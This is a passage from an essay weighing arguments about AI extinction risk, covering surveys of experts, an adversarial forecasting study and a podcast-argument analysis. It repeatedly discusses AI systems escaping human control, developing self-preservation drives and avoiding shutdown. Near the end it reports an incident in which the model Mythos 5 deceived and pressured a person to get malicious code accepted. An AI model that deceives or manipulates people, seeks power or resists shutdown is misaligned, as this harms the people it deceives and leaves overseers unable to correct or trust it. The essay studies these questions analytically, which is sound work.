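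Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident of this if such risks are too uncertain to estimate. The same reader agreed with their advice to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

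### Pascal's mugging

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that a rational person models uncertainty with probabilities, so someone who suspects that the case for AI risk rests on a mistake should lower their estimate, but not to zero. The paper concludes that the case still stands. A nonzero probability, however, is too weak a standard, because the existence of Russell's teapot also has a nonzero probability.

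Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for what can go wrong when any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and save a trillion lives. You hardly believe him, but if you multiply the tiny chance by the huge reward, handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. If you still hesitate, he can promise more lives. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in arguments that count everyone who might ever be born. These arguments treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, so even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else.

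The usual reply is that the chance is not minute. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. The case also does not depend on counting future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion living people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an estimate of 1 per cent would call for drastic measures, but they object that nobody has good grounds for that estimate.

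Pascal's mugging is a good objection to anyone who stops trying to show that extinction is reasonably likely and argues instead that a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough. A threshold like Russell's rules out that argument. However, if the threshold applies to each project separately, a hundred projects could each stay just below it and together far exceed it.

### The cost of waiting

Critics also object that if advanced AI would cure diseases, people who could have been saved will die during every year of delay. This objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the size of the risk. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and that a delay would let researchers eliminate a given risk of extinction. The table shows the longest delay that would prevent more deaths than it caused, counting only the eight billion people alive now.

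| Extinction risk removed | Expected deaths avoided | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 80 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | About 3 days |

If the sceptic is right about the risk, even a week's delay would do more harm than good, but if the risk is 1 per cent, decades of delay could be worthwhile. Appealing to the benefits of AI therefore can't settle the dispute, because people must first know roughly how large the risk is.

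The calculation favours caution because a real delay might remove only part of the risk or just postpone it, but it also gives no weight to future generations, which favours haste. It also leaves out who bears the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of rules against releasing AI models openly, under which people and companies who benefit from open models would have to make a sacrifice because of a danger they may not believe in.

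### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is relevant to whether people should spend time and money on extinction risk, but not to how large that risk is. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which a company would have little reason to do if it wanted attention on those risks. Politicians have also continued to address present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that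 public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

They concede that some trade-off is possible. An hour spent removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, and regulators have limited time. But some measures serve both purposes. Outside experts allowed to inspect a model before its release could look for both racial bias and signs that it would deceive its overseers.

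According to a related argument, AI becomes catastrophic only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, which people have good reasons to guard against anyway, so they need not devote much to studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying the disasters they might lead to. If the argument counts every mistake as a human failing, it becomes true but gives no guidance on what to do.

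The events of September 2026 offer a rough test of the distraction argument. Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views, and extinction became a common topic of conversation. According to Axios, Americans had long been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Their anger about these present harms did not depend on ignoring the risk of extinction, but it is too early to say whether fear of extinction will strengthen that anger or crowd it out.

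## Is control what the two sides disagree about?

Russell assumes that anyone who dismisses extinction risk needs one of his two ways out. Sceptics with other reasons may fail to answer him and still feel he has missed the point. Researchers have looked for those reasons by surveying AI experts, having forecasters with opposite views argue for weeks, and comparing arguments from podcast interviews.

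A crux is a question that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their answer to it. People can argue about a question that isn't a crux for either of them. If two neighbours disagree about whether a footbridge is safe, one might distrust it because she thinks it is sixty years old. The other might think it is newer, but trust it because an engineer inspected it last month. The bridge's age is a crux for her, since proof that it was new would reassure her, but not for him, because he would trust the bridge however old it was.

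Control is the crux for both sides only if worried people would relax after learning that somebody had solved the control problem, and sceptics would start worrying after learning that nobody could solve it.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and ten at most were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these six:

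| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
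| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found that the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought it would have no goals of its own, they could switch it off, and others exaggerated the danger. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to be concerned.

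These averages give some support to the idea that control divides the two sides. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.64 points on the off switch, more than on any other statement except the one about overstated risks, which is close to being the conclusion. They differed by only 0.36 on self-preservation drives. But with so few safety researchers, two or three unusual people could have changed these averages considerably.

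The beliefs in each cluster are also less closely related than the clusters' names suggest. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that strength one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held a mixture of views. For example, 43 per cent thought people overstated catastrophic risks and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both.

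Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the survey can't show whether reading about safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it.

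In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, then asked for the same ratings again. One text was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". Another, which served as a baseline, was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four produced a statistically significant change in views. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes is also a short time for people to reconsider a view of their own field.

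### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics from the 2022 tournament that had shown a wide gap between experts and superforecasters, and nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position.

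The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The table gives each group's median answers to this question and some related ones.

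| Forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
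| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that it would arrive, so they were not relying on Russell's first way out. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate that powerful AI will arrive gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, which is about 23 per cent for the worried group and about one in 750 for the sceptics. This calculation is rough, because a group's two medians may come from different people, but it shows that almost none of the gap comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI is possible.

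In the terms of the worked example, the groups roughly agree about *p* but differ about *q*, the chance that people keep control, or *r*, the chance that losing control kills everyone, or both. We can't tell which from the totals. A sceptic who is unusually confident that people will keep control could reach one in 750 by putting the chance of losing it at one in 150 and the chance that this kills everyone at 20 per cent. A sceptic without that unusual confidence could reach the same figure by putting the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the chance that everyone then dies at one in 75.

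The more detailed forecasts suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about what AI would do on its own. They differed by a factor of about 17 on deliberate human misuse, but by a factor of 600 on extinction that AI causes intentionally. The difficulty of killing everyone also matters, since the sceptics thought AI was about eight times more likely to kill 60 per cent of humanity than to cause an existential catastrophe. But the groups' forecasts of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity still differed by a factor of 32, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

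If a negligible risk is one in a million or less, hardly any of these eleven sceptics thought the risk negligible. Their median final forecast was 0.12%, which is 1,200 times that threshold, and their lowest was exactly one in a million. Several said they were concerned about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They can accept Russell's weak conclusion while rejecting the other group's much higher estimates.

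### What would change their minds

The two groups barely converged. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of convergence, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly accurately. This counts against Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism, at least for people who have spent 80 hours on the subject.

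Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. They scored each question as a crux by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, which depends on how likely each possible answer is and how far it would move the forecast. An event that would change a forecast a lot is therefore a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen.

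Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. This question was about as informative as the worried group's best ones, but the answer would give Alice only about 2 per cent of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

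The next table shows five of the questions. The worried group started from a median of 25 per cent and the sceptics from 0.10 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's forecast if it happens | Sceptics' forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
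| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

The first row comes closest to testing Russell's framing. Both groups gave the same low chance of a solution to alignment by 2030, so they agreed on how hard it was to find one. A solution is a crux only for the worried group, because it would cut their estimate of the risk by more than nine-tenths but leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

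That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. Seven of the ten sceptics who answered said a solution would make them less concerned, though not by enough to move the median. The question was about a theoretical solution, as judged by experts the worried group would choose. A sceptic who expects engineers to keep control through testing and gradual improvement wouldn't think such a theory necessary, but would still be relying on Russell's second way out.

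In one recorded conversation, a sceptic given the pseudonym "Blake" put the risk at about one in a thousand without relying on people being able to control AI. Asked about existing safeguards, Blake said that they didn't seem good enough for powerful AI and that people might not invent better ones in time. "Wesley", from the worried group, agreed with both points but could not see how they led to such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a huge number of outcomes that nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people should survive in almost all of them.

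Blake had in effect granted that nobody has shown how to control superhuman AI. The two disagreed about what to expect when nobody can foresee the details. Both sides distrusted predictions that depend on a long chain of events. Many sceptics believed that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought a long chain would have to go right for it to survive.

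Rosenberg and colleagues sort most of the written arguments into four disputes: how soon AI will be capable enough, how common dangerous goals will be, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and whether society will respond well. The dispute about society's response is largely about control, and dangerous goals are part of the alignment problem. But the difficulty of killing everyone belongs to premise 3, and the two groups also disagreed widely about timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 per cent for the worried and 30 per cent for the sceptics, of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low wellbeing.

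Learning whether AI can replicate and avoid shutdown would bring pairs of opponents closer together than the answer to any other question, but it would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. Most of that would come from the worried participant becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. The sceptics could not have promised to raise their estimates much, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 per cent.

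Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The typical sceptic would give no weight to prominent alignment researchers becoming much less worried. Giving more weight to one's own side may be reasonable, since people expect those whose judgement they trust to change their minds for good reasons. But it also suggests that better arguments about control would not be enough to settle the dispute.

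### Where podcast guests part ways

The participants in that study knew that researchers were examining their reasons. Koçak and colleagues' podcast study, released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, instead used arguments from ordinary conversation. Two language models independently broke each argument into premises, and a third compared their work with the source and produced the final version. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and searched the resulting 9,182 pairs for premises that could not both be true.

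The models classified a disagreement as a consequence of another if resolving the other would make it disappear, and as a root disagreement otherwise. For example, if two people disagree about whether to evacuate a town because they disagree about whether a dam will burst, the root disagreement is about the dam. The table compares each type's share of the root disagreements with the share expected if disagreements matched the mix of premises in the arguments.

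| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less about whether extinction would be bad. The underlying disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy was about whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. It stemmed from different views on whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance.

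That pair fits Russell's framing well, but the wider debate fits it less neatly. The leading pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was about loss of control. They warned that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. The leading optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that no credible path to superintelligence exists in the near term. Another optimistic argument was that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it. As in the forecasting study, control mattered more to the people who were worried.

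This method finds contradictions between arguments, which are not necessarily cruxes. A guest might hold an opinion for a different reason than the one they gave on a podcast, or keep the opinion after losing the argument. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some of the contradictions or exposed new ones. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had represented the speakers fairly, and had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments. They did not check whether the models had correctly identified the root of each disagreement.

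### How the question changes the answer

The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, had 2,778 participants who had published at leading conferences. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent.

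Failure of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The higher figure probably reflects the wording, since naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. An effect that large is a reason not to treat either median as a measurement. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so neither gives a figure for extinction alone.

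A single percentage can also hide what kind of uncertainty a person has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one of its six faces has a star, and that three others might have one. Your evidence supports only a one in six chance of rolling a star, but you can't rule out a four in six chance. CSET calls the first figure "Belief" and the second "Plausibility". Some of the gap between the two sides may arise because sceptics report how much danger they have evidence for, while worried people report how much they can't rule out. Russell's dilemma is about what nobody has ruled out, so a sceptic can give a low forecast without contradicting him.

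None of these studies used a representative sample. A tenth of the people Field invited responded, and those with strong views about safety may have been more likely to do so. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, and found the worried ones partly through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The podcast guests are people one host found interesting. The studies can show which reasons some thoughtful people give, but not how common those reasons are among AI researchers or the public, or which side is right.

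### Do views from before 2026 still hold?

Most of this evidence is old for a fast-moving subject. The forecasters met weeks after the release of GPT-4. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that AI later achieved. This is some reason to doubt their 2450 date, but less reason to doubt their estimates of extinction.

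Faster progress matters most to sceptics who thought the danger was a long way off. One forecaster, "James", said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because by then AI would have had time to become capable, go wrong and kill everyone. If AI is developing decades faster than he expected, he has reason to raise his estimate for this century. The 42 per cent of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about may also have changed their minds, since many forecasters now think it is much closer.

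Other sceptics were waiting for evidence of dangerous behaviour. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI, and that their absence after sixty years should make people more sceptical. That argument has weakened since November 2025. In July 2026 Mythos 5 deceived and pressured a stranger to get malicious code accepted, and by September Amodei was saying that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Neither amounts to a lethal attack or runaway self-improvement, but sceptics can no longer say that there is no evidence of dangerous behaviour.

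The July incident also resembles an event the forecasters had considered. They estimated the chance that, by 2030, an AI system costing at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking or manipulating people on its own initiative, and that developers would then try to disable or destroy it. The sceptics put this at 5 per cent and the worried group at 30 per cent. Mythos 5's conduct fits much of the description, although stopping a test is different from disabling a model.

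Even clear evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides can interpret the same event differently. A worried person may notice that Mythos 5 deceived people without being told to, while a sceptic may notice that nobody was harmed. Some worried forecasters said they would be reassured if evaluators discovered dangerous abilities, because that would show the evaluations worked.
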